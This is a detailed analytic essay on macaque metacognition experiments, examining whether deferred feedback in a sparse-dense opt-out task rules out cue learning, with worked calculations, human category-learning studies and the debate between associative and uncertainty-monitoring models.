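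Couchman and colleagues make a bolder claim about learning theory. They argue that separating performance from reinforcement bears on whether reinforcement is critical in binding stimuli to responses in animal learning. The monkeys still worked for food and received timeouts, so performance was separated from reinforcement only on individual trials. That separation also depends on how thoroughly the rearranged summaries concealed which answers had earned which outcomes. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church say only that deferral makes it "difficult" to match outcomes to answers, and an animal that managed to do so could have learned about the new stimuli from the feedback.

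## Whether reordered feedback prevents cue learning

Englund and Beran call it "very difficult or even impossible" for a monkey to link a particular reward or timeout to a particular response. This is usually true within a single block, but a monkey works through many blocks, and the boxes vary between them. Blocks that contain a box near the boundary will lead to timeouts more often than blocks without one. A monkey that kept track of this could learn which boxes lead to timeouts without learning the outcome of any individual trial.

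### Estimating accuracy from block totals

Suppose an animal works in blocks of four trials, with boxes drawn at random and no opt-outs, and gets 80% of its answers right overall. Call that overall accuracy *m*, and let *r* be the share of right answers in a given block, so that the animal receives 4*r* pellets at the end of it. If the block contains a certain box, the other three trials contribute 3*m* pellets on average, which is 2.4. Subtracting these leaves an estimate of the animal's accuracy on that box:

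4*r* − 3*m*

A single estimate of this kind can be impossible, such as 160% accuracy for a block that earns four pellets or −40% for one that earns two. But over many blocks, the estimates average out to the true accuracy. Blocks with an easy box that the animal gets right 95% of the time earn 3.35 pellets on average, and blocks with a hard box that it gets right half the time earn 2.9. The difference of 0.45 pellets equals the difference in accuracy between the two boxes.

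The drawback of block totals is that they are noisier than immediate feedback. With immediate feedback, the outcome for a box varies only with whether the animal is right about that box, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) for an accuracy of *p*. A block total also varies with whether the other three answers are right. At an accuracy of 0.8, each of these adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance, or 0.48 in all.

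| | Immediate feedback | Block total |
|---|---|---|
| Variance for the 95% box | 0.0475 | 0.5275 |
| Variance for the 50% box | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Sum | 0.2975 | 1.2575 |
| Trials with each box until the difference is twice its standard error | 6 | 25 |

The animal therefore needs about 4.2 times as many trials to tell the two boxes apart, but 25 trials with each box is not many for a laboratory macaque. One macaque in Smith and colleagues' 2015 paper on formal models completed about 3,000 trials of a sparse-dense task with 60 density levels, or about 50 trials per level.

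At 80% accuracy, 41% of four-trial blocks (0.8⁴) are entirely correct, so the animal knows the outcome of every trial in them. The animal could also learn more crudely by noticing which boxes tend to appear in blocks without a timeout. Of the blocks containing the easy box, 49% have no timeout, compared with 26% for the hard box. An animal that registered only whether a timeout came, and never counted pellets, would need five to six times as many trials as with immediate feedback.

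Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem learning from label proportions. A program receives groups of items and the share of each group that belongs to a certain class, and has to learn to classify single items. A program that predicts an AI model's errors could learn from block totals in the same way. The groups have to differ in composition. If every block held the same four boxes, an animal that answered all of them could never tell from the totals which one was hard. Experimenters could repeat the same boxes in every block to make the totals less informative, but this would work poorly in a task with an opt-out. Most of the timeouts would disappear in blocks where the animal happened to skip the hard box, so it could still learn from the totals which box was hard.

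### What the animal would have to remember

The animal needs to remember its impressions of all four boxes and its answers to them, but not the order of the trials, until the last pellet or timeout arrives. It also needs a sense of how many pellets a block usually brings, and a stored value for each impression and answer that it can adjust from block to block.

Cue learning does not require the subtraction. Suppose the invented animal from the sparse-dense task, for which food is worth 1 and a timeout −2, credits the whole payoff of a block to every response it made in that block, including any opt-outs. At 80% accuracy an average trial is worth 0.4, so the other three trials add an average of 1.2 to the value of each response. The animal then values answering the easy box at 0.85 + 1.2 = 2.05, answering the hard box at −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and opting out at 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. All three values are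 too high by the same amount, so the animal still answers the easy box and opts out of the hard one. It would learn more slowly, though, because block payoffs vary more than single outcomes and it would have to adjust its values in smaller steps to keep them steady.

In a transfer experiment with immediate feedback, an animal like this one could develop a peak in opt-outs after roughly 50 trials of a new task with ten levels. If block totals slow learning by the same factor of 4.2, the peak would appear after about 210 trials, or a little over 50 blocks. Deferral therefore gives the experimenter more usable trials at the start of a new task, but still a limited number.

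### People learning categories under deferred feedback

These figures assume an ideal learner with a perfect memory of each block. The most detailed evidence on what real learners do with block totals comes from people. Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2013) borrowed the method from the animal experiments in *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*. Their participants sorted dot-filled rectangles into two categories and received feedback either after every trial or all together after every six. Some participants could solve the task by attending to a single feature, while others had an information-integration task, which required combining the rectangle's size with the density of its dots. Deferring feedback impaired learning in the information-integration task but did not affect it in the single-feature task.

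Smith and colleagues took this as strong evidence for COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), a theory that people have two systems for learning categories. The explicit system tests rules in working memory, where it can also hold recent stimuli and answers until feedback arrives. The implicit system links stimuli directly to responses and depends on dopamine released soon after the response. The implicit system is close to what critics of animal metacognition mean by cue learning, so if deferring feedback disables it, the 2006 experiment with macaques looks much stronger.

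Psychologists give two accounts of how late feedback disrupts the implicit system. In one, the brain's trace of the stimulus and response has faded by the time the dopamine arrives, so there is nothing left to strengthen. In the other, which Price (2009) describes, the late dopamine alters connections unrelated to the response that earned it. An animal whose traces have faded learns nothing from block totals, however many blocks it completes. Credit that goes to the wrong trial can still be informative over many blocks, as long as the total includes that trial's outcome.

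*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2013 experiment with 87 students, each assigned 600 trials. In the single-feature task, small rectangles belonged in one category and large ones in the other. In the information-integration task, a rectangle belonged in Category A, in effect, if its level on a density scale was higher than its level on a size scale. Participants never saw these scales, and such a comparison is hard to put into words. Under deferred feedback, they answered six trials, then heard all the high tones, one for each correct answer, before the low tones, one for each error. A four-second wait followed each low tone.

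Over the last 100 trials, deferring feedback barely changed accuracy in the single-feature task (84%, against 85% with immediate feedback) but lowered it from 82% to 71% in the information-integration task. These averages exclude participants who scored below 60%, including eight of the 24 people in the deferred information-integration group, so they understate how much deferral lowered accuracy in that task.

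The deferred group's average of 71% is not evidence that its members learned to combine size and density. A participant who sorted the information-integration rectangles by size alone could have scored about 77%, because the two categories differed in average size (levels 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of about 13.6, and Φ(10/13.6) ≈ 0.77). The group with immediate feedback scored 82%, which is higher than size alone could produce, so at least some of its participants must have combined the two features.

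This could mean that deferral blocked implicit learning, but 600 trials are too few to distinguish blocked learning from slow learning. In blocks of six, each total also depends on luck in the other five answers, which raises the factor of 4.2 to about 6.4. By that rough measure, 600 trials with deferred feedback provide as much information as 94 with immediate feedback. Even in the single-feature task, Edmunds and colleagues found in an unplanned analysis that the deferred group was clearly behind over the first 100 trials, although it later caught up.

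### The dispute over difficulty

Another weakness of the 2013 comparison was that one task required one feature and the other required two, so deferral may do more harm to harder tasks. *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems* (Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky, 2019) tested this by adding a conjunction task. Its rule has two parts but is easy to say, for example "short, upright lines belong in Category A, and all others in Category B". COVIS assigns this task to the explicit system, which deferral should leave intact, but deferral impaired it about as much as the information-integration task. Le Pelley and colleagues concluded that the original result reflected the burden on memory and gave no reason to infer two learning systems.

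However, they had also replaced the dotted rectangles with plain lines that varied in length and angle. Edmunds and colleagues therefore ran the conjunction task with both kinds of stimuli. In their first experiment with lines, they got the same result as Le Pelley and colleagues: across the two tasks, accuracy fell from 82% to 71%, with no sign that deferral affected one task more than the other. Their other experiments gave the following accuracies over the last 100 trials:

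| Stimuli | Task | Immediate | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Conjunction | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Conjunction | 76% | 72% |
| Dots | Information integration | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, repeat | Conjunction | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, repeat | Information integration | 82% | 70% |

With dots, the original difference returned even though both tasks now required two features, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation. But COVIS doesn't explain why deferred feedback should impair performance on the conjunction task with lines and hardly at all with dots. Edmunds and colleagues consider whether people found the dotted rectangles so complex that they fell back on one feature in the conjunction task, which would make it resemble the single-feature task. They point out that the same should then have happened in the information-integration task. They also acknowledge that their design partly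 confounds two changes, because participants with deferred feedback waited longer for it and never learned which answers it referred to.

Who is right about the two systems matters less for the macaque experiments, because the sparse-dense task has a single relevant feature, density, and both sides agree that people learn single-feature tasks well under deferred feedback. If COVIS is correct, deferral disables direct links between stimuli and responses but not rules, and "skip the boxes of middling density" is a single-feature rule. If Le Pelley and colleagues are correct, deferral only makes learning harder in proportion to the demands on memory, which are small with one feature to follow. On either view, an animal that learns as people do could discover from block totals which densities to skip.

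### Monkeys and displaced reinforcement

Macaques might not learn as people do, but direct evidence shows that they can at least connect an outcome with a response that came before their latest one. In *Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) learn two-choice discriminations under displaced reinforcement* (2020), Smith, Jackson and Church trained four macaques on a series of tasks in which each trial's outcome came only after the monkey had seen the next stimulus and responded to it. The monkeys still learned successfully. The paper suggests that they may have switched to another way of learning, perhaps a more explicit one like that of humans. *One-back reinforcement dissociates implicit-procedural and explicit-declarative category learning* (2018) reports that the same kind of lag strongly separates implicit from explicit category learning.

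Lagged feedback is harder to learn from than a block summary in one way, because each outcome depends entirely on the previous trial and an animal that always credited its most recent response would learn nothing. The macaques must have retained something about the earlier stimulus and response throughout the next trial. Lagged feedback is easier in another way, because each outcome belonged to exactly one response, always the same distance back, so the monkeys never had to work out which of several answers had been wrong.

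The animals' success also doesn't require explicit reasoning. Suppose each response leaves a trace, which theorists call an eligibility trace, that fades by half with every further trial, and the animal credits each outcome to its recent responses in proportion to their remaining traces. With lagged feedback, most of the credit goes to the wrong response, but these errors are unrelated to the stimulus and average out, while the smaller share that goes to the response that produced the outcome accumulates. The animal would learn slowly but in the right direction. A trace that lasted through a block of four trials and the delivery of the pellets would allow the same kind of learning from a block summary.

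A macaque can learn very slowly even when the necessary information is available. One monkey in *Categorization* (Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) sorted shapes into two families, and four of the shapes belonged to the family they did not resemble. After 60,000 trials, about 15,000 of them with these exceptions, and another 8,000 correction trials on the exceptions, he was still putting them in the wrong family. Two of the study's three monkeys eventually learned the exceptions. Density is much easier to learn, since what an animal learns about one box helps with similar boxes, whereas each exception belongs to a different family from the shapes it resembles. Still, the factor of 4.2 is best read as a lower limit on how much deferral slows a real monkey that learns from totals.

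### What deferral blocks and what it slows

How much deferral hinders cue learning depends on what an animal remembers until the end of the block and how it uses the summary. The table gives the number of trials needed to tell the 95% box from the 50% box, relative to the number needed with immediate feedback, for blocks of four and an overall accuracy of 80%.

| How the animal uses the summary | What it has to retain | Trials needed |
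|---|---|---|
| Credits only the first outcome to its last answer | Its last impression and answer | About 900 times as many |
| Credits the total to its last answer | Its last impression and answer | 17 times |
| Notes whether a timeout followed any of its four answers | All four impressions and answers | 5.6 times |
| Credits the total to all four answers | All four impressions and answers | 4.2 times |

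In practice, deferral blocks learning only in the first row, the simplest kind of conditioning, in which whatever follows a response strengthens or weakens it. Because the experimenters deliver all the rewards first, the first outcome is food unless every answer in the block was wrong, which happens in fewer than two blocks in a thousand. The animal would need more than 5,000 trials with each box to detect the difference. The 2015 paper says deferral blocks the normal pathways for procedural learning. Those pathways probably work much like this, so the claim is reasonable for them.

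Deferral slows the other learners in the table but does not stop them from learning. This is surprising for the animal that credits the total to its last answer, since it remembers no more than the animal in the first row. It still learns because the total always includes the outcome of the last trial, even though the other three trials obscure it.

A learner that tries out rules avoids most of the difficulty, because it doesn't need to assign credit to individual boxes. In the mixture from the transfer example, 40% of trials are hard, and the animal gets half of these and 95% of the easy ones right. If it answers every trial, it receives an average of 0.92 timeouts per block. If it skips every hard trial for a few blocks, the average falls to 0.12. The drop would be noticeable after about six blocks of each kind. Skipping the same share of trials at random would reduce the average only to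 0.55, so the animal could also learn that it matters which trials it skips. It would have to find the right rule, but there are few possible rules on a single scale of density.

A rule of this kind still counts as cue learning, because the animal learns it from food and timeouts without consulting its own uncertainty. The category-learning experiments support the view that deferral obstructs one mechanism of cue learning, but not the stronger view that an animal that skips stimuli selectively under deferral can't have learned from the feedback which ones to skip.

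### What a block-summary learner would have done in 2006

The successful macaque of 2006 neither moved his breakpoint toward the true boundary nor opted out most often at the densities where he was most often wrong. This is the best evidence that he was not learning from block totals, because an animal that attributed those totals to particular densities would slowly learn the real payoffs and then do one or the other.

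Generalization between neighboring densities would weaken this prediction but not eliminate it. If the learned values spread a few bins in each direction, the lowest would be around Bin 11, near the middle of the range between his breakpoint and the true boundary, where his responses had poor results. But his opt-outs were centered on the breakpoint, at Bin 9.

A block-summary learner also wouldn't have needed long to discover the payoffs. The monkey skipped Bins 6 and 13 equally often, but his accuracy differed so much between them that such a learner could detect the gap from block totals after about ten answered trials at each, if his overall accuracy was near 80%. A real monkey might need many more trials, and this one may not have had enough. In that case he hadn't yet learned the payoffs from the totals, so they can't have guided his opt-outs.

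The argument against block-summary learning therefore depends at least as much on his misplaced breakpoint as on the feedback schedule. If he had switched from "sparse" to "dense" at the true boundary, the boxes he found hardest to classify would also have had the worst payoffs. A block-summary learner and an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would then have produced the same peak in opt-outs, and researchers could not have distinguished them, even with deferred feedback.

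## Learning carried over from trials with immediate feedback

Even in the new density ranges, the macaque that succeeded in the 2006 study got immediate food and timeouts for the easiest boxes. If he applied what he learned from those boxes to the hard ones in between, he needed no feedback on the hard ones. This explanation is a bigger problem for the experimenters than learning from block totals, because it could be true even if deferring feedback worked exactly as they intended.

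### Generalization from the easy boxes

Le Pelley understood Couchman and colleagues to be claiming that they had ruled out low-level associative learning, and in 2012 he responded with a simple associative model of reinforcement learning. He reports that the model accounts for the key findings of their study and for several other results that researchers had considered a problem for associative models.

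In their 2015 paper on formal models, Smith and colleagues describe the model as a set of stimulus-response registers. The model updates these registers over trials to record the reinforcement history of each response to each stimulus, and that history shapes later choices. The registers contain no estimate of how sure the animal is.

During deferred feedback, the registers for hard boxes receive no usable outcomes, but they can still acquire a value through generalization. For example, a pigeon that has earned grain for pecking a yellow light will also peck an orange one, though less.

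In an invented example, an animal gets immediate feedback on boxes from Bin 26, the densest of 26 bins. Its tendency to answer "dense" there starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward 1 each time the answer earns food. For any other box, the tendency is the one at Bin 26 multiplied by e^(−*d*/6), where *d* is the distance in bins. After 22 rewarded answers, the tendency is about 0.90 at Bin 26, 0.33 at Bin 20 and 0.12 at Bin 14. The animal is much less inclined to answer "dense" at Bin 14 than at Bin 20, even though it has never received an outcome for a box from either bin. As long as the hard boxes are the ones furthest from the training boxes, this tendency tracks difficulty quite well.

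The sparse-dense task has this layout, as does any task in which the experimenter teaches the two ends of a scale with immediate feedback and saves the middle for the deferred phase. The lack of feedback on the hard trials is therefore not enough to show that a monkey was monitoring his uncertainty.

### Opting out around Bin 9

Generalization can also produce a peak in opt-outs in the wrong place. The next example is only an illustration: nobody fitted its numbers to the monkey's data, and they do not come from Le Pelley's model. Let "dense" have a strength of 1 at Bin 26 and "sparse" a strength of 0.22 at Bin 1. Both fade with distance at the same rate as before, and the opt-out has a strength of 0.1 everywhere. At Bin *n*,

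dense = e^(−(26 − *n*)/6)

sparse = 0.22 × e^(−(*n* − 1)/6)

and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. The last column of the table gives the real monkey's accuracy for comparison.

| Bin | Strength of "sparse" | Strength of "dense" | Strongest response | Monkey's share right when he answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.016 | sparse | |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.030 | sparse | |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.036 | opt out | 95% |
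| 9 | 0.058 | 0.059 | opt out | About 50% |
| 12 | 0.035 | 0.097 | opt out | |
| 13 | 0.030 | 0.115 | dense | 24% |
| 26 | 0.003 | 1.000 | dense | |

The animal opts out in Bins 6 to 12, centered on Bin 9. Neither formula includes the true boundary, which lies between Bins 13 and 14. If an experimenter moved that boundary several bins either way, the payoffs in the middle of the scale would change, but the animal would still opt out in the same seven bins as long as it received immediate feedback only at the two ends.

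Opt-outs that do not follow local reward history may therefore still result from cue learning. They rule out only the form in which the animal learns about each density from the outcomes at that density. Smith and colleagues argued in their 2009 review that an associative explanation predicts the most opt-outs where the reward history is poorest. That is correct for an animal that has had usable feedback throughout the range, but an animal that learned only at the ends of the range has no reward history in the middle for its opt-outs to follow.

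The illustration only partly matches the monkey's results. With perceptual noise of 3 bins (one standard deviation), the animal in the illustration would opt out of 52% of the boxes in Bin 6 and 39% of those in Bin 13, whereas the monkey opted out equally often in both. When it answered at Bin 6, it would be right 96% of the time, close to the monkey's 95%. When it answered at Bin 13, it would be right only about 1% of the time, because it would answer "sparse" only if it mistook the box for one more than seven bins sparser. The monkey was right 24% of the time, which would require noise of nearly 8 bins at Bin 13. He may have seen denser boxes much less precisely, or sometimes answered "sparse" for reasons unrelated to density.

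This misfit does not favor the experimenters' own account, in which the monkey opts out when his impression falls between two decision criteria. If the criteria are 5.7 and 12.2, a monkey following that rule responds to every impression exactly as the animal in the table does.

### The bias toward "dense"

The weakest part of the illustration is the figure of 0.22, which makes "dense" about 4.5 times as strong at its end of the scale as "sparse" is at the other. This is a strong assumption, since the monkey could earn food for both answers. With enough immediate feedback at the two ends, both strengths should approach 1. The two curves would then cross in the middle of the scale, at 13.5, with a strength of about 0.12. This is higher than the opt-out's 0.1, so the animal would never opt out.

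In general, if "sparse" has a strength of *S* at Bin 1, the curves cross at

13.5 + 3 ln *S*

For *S* = 0.22 this gives 9.0, and for *S* = 0.5 it gives 11.4, with opt-outs only in Bins 11 and 12. Opt-outs disappear once *S* passes about 0.65. If learning is so slow that each reward closes only a hundredth of the gap to 1, "Sparse" reaches 0.22 after 25 rewards, and about 80 more would end opting out. An animal that works through thousands of trials would pass this point quickly. On these assumptions, the peak at Bin 9 would be a brief stage in training, which is hard to reconcile with a monkey who kept opting out adaptively from one density range to the next.

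One of the better cue-learning explanations for the off-center breakpoint is that the monkey perceived ratios of density rather than differences. If the bins rose in equal steps of lit pixels, and the densest boxes had about 4.5 times as many pixels as the sparsest, the middle of a logarithmic scale would fall at Bin 9. The "sparse" and "dense" responses could be equally strong at their own ends and still cross at Bin 9, and a slightly stronger opt-out response would win around that crossing. This explanation fails if the experimenters had already spaced the bins by equal ratios.

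The other possibility is that the monkey carried the bias over from an earlier range. After a move from sparse boxes to denser ones, what he had learned about boxes in both ranges would pull his breakpoint toward the sparse end of the new range, which is where it was. If so, his breakpoint should have shifted toward the dense end after a move to a sparser range, and the experimenters could check their records for this. If it did, his opt-outs were centered on a point that earlier immediate feedback had helped to set.

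Neither explanation requires the monkey to learn anything during the deferred phase, and each is more plausible than an unexplained preference for "dense". They make the response-strength account a serious possibility, but they also make it easier to fit the account to a misplaced peak after the fact. The account would be more convincing if someone predicted the peak's position from the monkey's training before looking at his opt-outs.

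### Reinforcement and information

Critics had made a version of this argument three years before Le Pelley. In a 2009 review, Smith and colleagues had objected to experiments that reward the opt-out directly. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti replied in *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009) that an opt-out makes no sense without an incentive, even for a subject that knows it does not know.

In one thought experiment, a quiz show host asks which of two soccer teams won a championship. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer costs nothing, and the contestant can also say "don't know". A contestant with no interest in soccer is completely uncertain and knows it. She should still guess, because a guess is worth $500 on average and "don't know" is worth nothing. So whether a subject opts out depends on the payoffs, and even a subject with perfect metacognition may never do so.

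The quiz example is right about incentives, but unlike the quiz, the macaque experiments have a timeout penalty, and if the timeout is long enough, an unrewarded opt-out is better than a guess. Jozefowiez and colleagues could accept this, since avoiding a timeout is also reinforcement. But the example cannot show that experimenters gain nothing by removing the direct reward for opting out, because that reward makes opting out more attractive on easy trials as well as hard ones.

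The critics describe their own formal model in an earlier article from the same exchange, *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?* Like the invented animal in the sparse-dense task, the simulated animal makes whichever response has the highest payoff for its noisy impression. They applied the model to Foote and Crystal's rats, which earned as many pellets on average by guessing as by skipping the test. A rat that valued pellets in proportion to their number would therefore gain nothing by skipping, so the critics assumed diminishing returns, with *n* pellets worth *n*^*c*. The best fit had *c* = 0.46, which makes the three pellets for skipping worth about 73% (0.5^0.46) as much as the six for a correct answer, so the simulated rat skips any test that it has less than a 73% chance of getting right.

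The simulated rat skips difficult tests most often, and it is more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it has to take. Many researchers had treated these two results together as sufficient evidence of metacognition. The model differed from the real rats in two ways. It predicted too few skips at the easiest durations, and it predicted that being able to skip would improve accuracy at every duration, when the real rats improved only on the hardest test.

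The payoff model would not have predicted the 2006 macaque's opt-outs, since they did not follow the real payoffs. Jozefowiez and colleagues instead explain his data by a competition in which a "low but nonzero tendency" to opt out wins wherever the tendencies to give either answer are weak. The illustration with 26 bins puts this suggestion into numbers. They also argue that deferring reinforcement only weakened the link between the monkey's opt-outs and his real chance of being right. This is a fair description of the equal opt-outs at 95% and 24% correct, but it does not explain why the opt-outs were still so orderly around his breakpoint, which the competition does explain.

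More importantly, they argue that the debate should be about what information the animal uses, not whether it learned through reinforcement. Every one of these tasks is a discrimination, and animals learn any discrimination through reinforcement. They compare this with research on number sense, where an animal picks the larger set of dots to get food. Researchers do not conclude from the food reward that the animal has no sense of number. They ask whether it responds to the number of dots or to something that varies with number. Likewise, an animal might learn through food and timeouts to opt out in response to the density of a box, the weakness of its response tendencies or its own uncertainty. Jozefowiez and colleagues add that monkeys and pigeons both learn through reinforcement, but pigeons apparently do not show the same sensitivity to their chance of success, so the two must be using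 different information.

This is a good argument, but it also works against the critics. If every account of an opt-out task is associative, then showing that a monkey's performance is associative is not evidence that the monkey was not monitoring its uncertainty. The critics would have to show that the monkey responded to density or to weak tendencies rather than to uncertainty, and the 2006 data do not settle that.

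According to Beran (2019), the critics also argued in 2009 that even if their model failed, this would not strengthen the case for metacognition in animals. They conceded that the model might not explain some recent experiments. They are right that the failure of one associative model does not rule out others. But it should still strengthen the case somewhat, because when one of a handful of serious explanations for a result fails, the rest, including monitoring, become more probable.

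### How much "associative" covers

The argument resumed in 2014, when Smith and colleagues published *Animal metacognition: A tale of two comparative psychologies*, a critique of attempts to describe animals' opt-outs in low-level associative terms. Several researchers wrote commentaries, including Le Pelley ("Primate polemic"). In *Metacognition as discrimination*, Basile and Hampton (2014) agreed with many of the criticisms but doubted that Smith and colleagues' alternative would help specify the mechanisms of metacognition. They proposed treating metacognition as a discrimination problem and studying it with the methods of comparative psychophysics. Jozefowiez and colleagues had recommended something similar, but Basile and Hampton were much more open to the possibility that the animal discriminates an internal state.

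In *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies*, their reply to commentaries, Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014) saw a strong consensus that researchers must look beyond associationism to understand animal metacognition. Subias and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers agree low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behavior. Which explanations this rules out depends on what people mean by "associative".

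In the narrowest sense of "associative", an animal changes its response to a stimulus only because of the outcomes that followed that response to that stimulus. The results from bins 6 and 13 are good evidence against this. In the broadest sense, which Jozefowiez and colleagues come close to adopting, any discrimination that depends on reinforcement is associative, so no experiment that rewards its subjects with food could count against an associative explanation. Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, writes that comparative psychologists normally accept a cognitive explanation only after ruling out the associative ones. Researchers had done that by 2006 if "associative" has its narrowest sense, but they could never do it under the broadest.

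The associative account that is fair to test lies between these two. Generalization is a standard part of conditioning theory, so critics can appeal to it without stretching the word "associative". If a monkey opts out because tendencies learned on easy boxes have faded, its behavior is associative in an ordinary sense, and deferred feedback has not ruled out that explanation.

Smith and colleagues report that Basile, Hampton and others tested macaques on a computerized memory task in 2015, examined rival explanations one by one, and found no support for six of them, including response competition. This counts against weak tendencies as a general explanation of how macaques use an opt-out. It is less informative about the density task, where the stimuli form a scale and the animal can generalize from easy boxes at both ends.

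### Two models with the same curve

In a 2015 paper, Smith and colleagues complained that editors and reviewers had come to treat a good fit by an associative model as a reason to reject a metacognitive interpretation. They mentioned a distinguished colleague whom seeing such a fit had converted. To show how much a good fit proves, they fitted two models to the same data from Murph, the macaque that had classified 60 levels of density.

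The associative model is the one with exponentially fading answers and a constant opt-out, and its two adjustable parameters are the rate of fading and the strength of the opt-out. The monitoring model also has two, the positions of its confidence criteria, which came out at Levels 27.1 and 34.2. (With the associative model's fitted values, strengths that started at 1 at each end would give an opt-out zone of about 16 levels, more than twice as wide as the gap between the criteria. The strength curves in the fitted model probably start higher or fall in a different way.)

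Both models reproduced Murph's 180 response proportions closely, with an average error per proportion of 0.019 for the associative model and 0.014 for the monitoring model. Smith and colleagues do not claim that this difference favors monitoring. They next fitted the monitoring model to the associative model's output, and the average discrepancy was only 0.0013.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the associative model could imitate the monitoring model. They simulated 17 monitoring animals whose criteria ranged from coinciding, so that the animal never opted out, to 32 levels apart. The associative model could match each animal by raising the strength of its opt-out response. A single logistic curve related that strength to the distance between the criteria and accounted for 99.93% of the variance. They conclude that the two models are the same mathematics under different names, and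 that researchers should remove both from the debate about what animals are thinking.

The imitation is slightly less general than this suggests. All 17 simulated animals had criteria at equal distances from Level 30, in the middle of the scale. The monitoring model can also put both criteria near the sparse end, because each is free to move. The associative model cannot do this with a single rate of fading for both answers, because the two answers are then equally strong in the middle. To imitate the 2006 macaque, whose breakpoint was at Bin 9 of 26, it would need a third parameter, such as the bias in the illustration or a different scale of perceived density. One extra parameter is not enough to decide between the models, but the argument from deferred feedback depends most on this macaque, whose misplaced breakpoint the two-parameter associative model cannot reproduce.

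### What the equivalence gives each side

If an associative model fits an animal's opt-outs, that does not show that the animal learned them associatively, because a monitoring model would also fit. Smith and colleagues call inferring associative learning from such a fit affirming the consequent, and compare it to concluding that it must be raining because someone has an umbrella. Le Pelley's title says that simple reinforcement learning "explains" uncertainty in animals, but a fit alone does not support that claim.

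His main argument requires much less than that. As he understood them, Couchman and colleagues had claimed that their results ruled out associative learning. One associative model that produces the results is enough to refute that claim, even if many other models produce them too. The equivalence therefore doesn't weaken his rebuttal. If anything, it strengthens it, because it suggests that an associative account will be available for almost any smooth peak in opt-outs.

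It also weakens two arguments for uncertainty monitoring. The 2009 review presented the symmetrical peak around Bin 9 as a sign of decision criteria, but fading response strengths can produce a similar peak. In the 2015 paper, Smith and colleagues argue that when humans and monkeys produce nearly identical graphs, the simplest assumption is that they use similar processes. This argument depends on similar graphs usually coming from similar processes, but their own simulations show that quite different processes can produce the same graph in this task. Their stronger argument is that humans and macaques have a common ancestry and corresponding brain structures, which would be a reason to expect similar processes even if the graphs were less alike.

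Smith and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such models have nothing to contribute. They compared two finished curves, each fitted to the animal's final performance, but a model that includes a learning rule also predicts how the curve should change with training. Researchers could estimate the strengths of "sparse" and "dense" from the phase with immediate feedback, hold them fixed, and test whether they predict where the animal opts out when feedback is deferred. They could then give the animal extra practice on the sparsest boxes only. In a model with fading strengths, a stronger "sparse" answer should move the breakpoint toward the dense end and narrow the range of densities where the animal opts out. The two-criterion model could fit that result by moving its criteria, but it does not predict it.

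Exemplar theory, an influential theory of categories, holds that animals remember individual examples spread out in a mental space, so even a perfectly typical new item is far from some of them. A macaque should therefore accept such an item slightly less often than other theories predict. In a 2008 experiment by Smith, Redford and Haas, a macaque accepted the most typical items as often as possible, and exemplar theory's predictions were consistently off by about 10 percentage points. This failure was informative because the theory's prediction was fixed in advance. A response-strength model could be tested in the same way if its parameters were fixed by the easy trials.

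Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence that opting out differs from the ordinary answers comes from an experiment without deferred feedback. In 2013, Smith, Coutinho and colleagues gave macaques a second task during the sparse-dense discrimination. The second task disrupted opt-outs far more than "sparse" and "dense" answers. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that opting out relies on working memory or executive attention, and they say associative modelers cannot explain the result.

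They overstate the point, because an opt-out that wins by a small margin is easy to disrupt. In the illustration with 26 bins, a 42% drop in the strength of the opt-out would eliminate it, while "dense" would lose only Bins 13 to 15 if its strength dropped by the same amount. But a load that weakened all three responses by the same proportion would change none of the animal's choices. The associative modeler therefore has to assume that a second task weakens the opt-out in particular, and the theory of fading response strengths gives no reason for this assumption. Smith and colleagues, however, had a reason to expect the result before they ran the experiment.

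## From ruling out cue learning to inferring metacognition

Suppose that deferring feedback had worked exactly as the experimenters intended, and that nothing the macaques had learned from the easy boxes told them which hard ones to skip. An argument for metacognition would then go like this:

1. The monkey opts out mainly on trials it finds hard.
2. It did not learn from food and timeouts which stimuli to skip.
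3. So it opts out in response to some signal that arises while it works on the trial.
4. An animal that opts out in response to such a signal is monitoring its own cognition.
5. So the monkey is metacognitive.

Deferred feedback supports only the second step. Smith and colleagues support the third with a separate argument about a hearing threshold task, in which an animal reports whether an interval contained a sound so faint that it hears it only half the time. An animal that sorts red from yellow could learn a third response for orange, but they argue that in the hearing task nothing lies between "sound" and "no sound" except being unable to tell. This makes it more likely that the animal responds to its own indecision. However, its impressions of loudness still vary, and it could learn a third response for middling impressions, just as it could for orange.

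Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The signal might be the monkey's own hesitation, a weak inclination to give either answer, a prediction that answering will end badly, or a feeling of uncertainty. Each of these should be most pronounced near the monkey's breakpoint, so each could produce opt-outs centered on Bin 9, whatever the real payoffs were. The 2006 results are consistent with all four, and the evidence that might distinguish them comes mostly from experiments that did not defer feedback.

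### Hesitation and weak inclinations

Hampton sorts explanations of metacognitive behavior into four classes: learned responses to cues in the environment, learned responses to the animal's own behavior, competition between responses, and introspection. Because introspection is private, he thinks researchers can probably infer it only by ruling out the others. He also doubts that his list is complete, and any argument by elimination is weaker if it may have missed an explanation.

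Some of the environmental cues are easy to overlook, such as a noise in the test room or an itch. Either can distract a monkey, and a monkey could learn to opt out whenever it has just been scratching. These opt-outs would be useful even under deferred feedback, but they would be scattered across the densities because itches don't depend on how many pixels are lit. A habit of opting out after hesitating would produce the orderly peak. If the 2006 macaque brought such a habit with him from earlier training, he needed no further feedback to use it. His response times could help test this explanation, since equal hesitation at Bins 6 and 13 would explain why he skipped both equally often.

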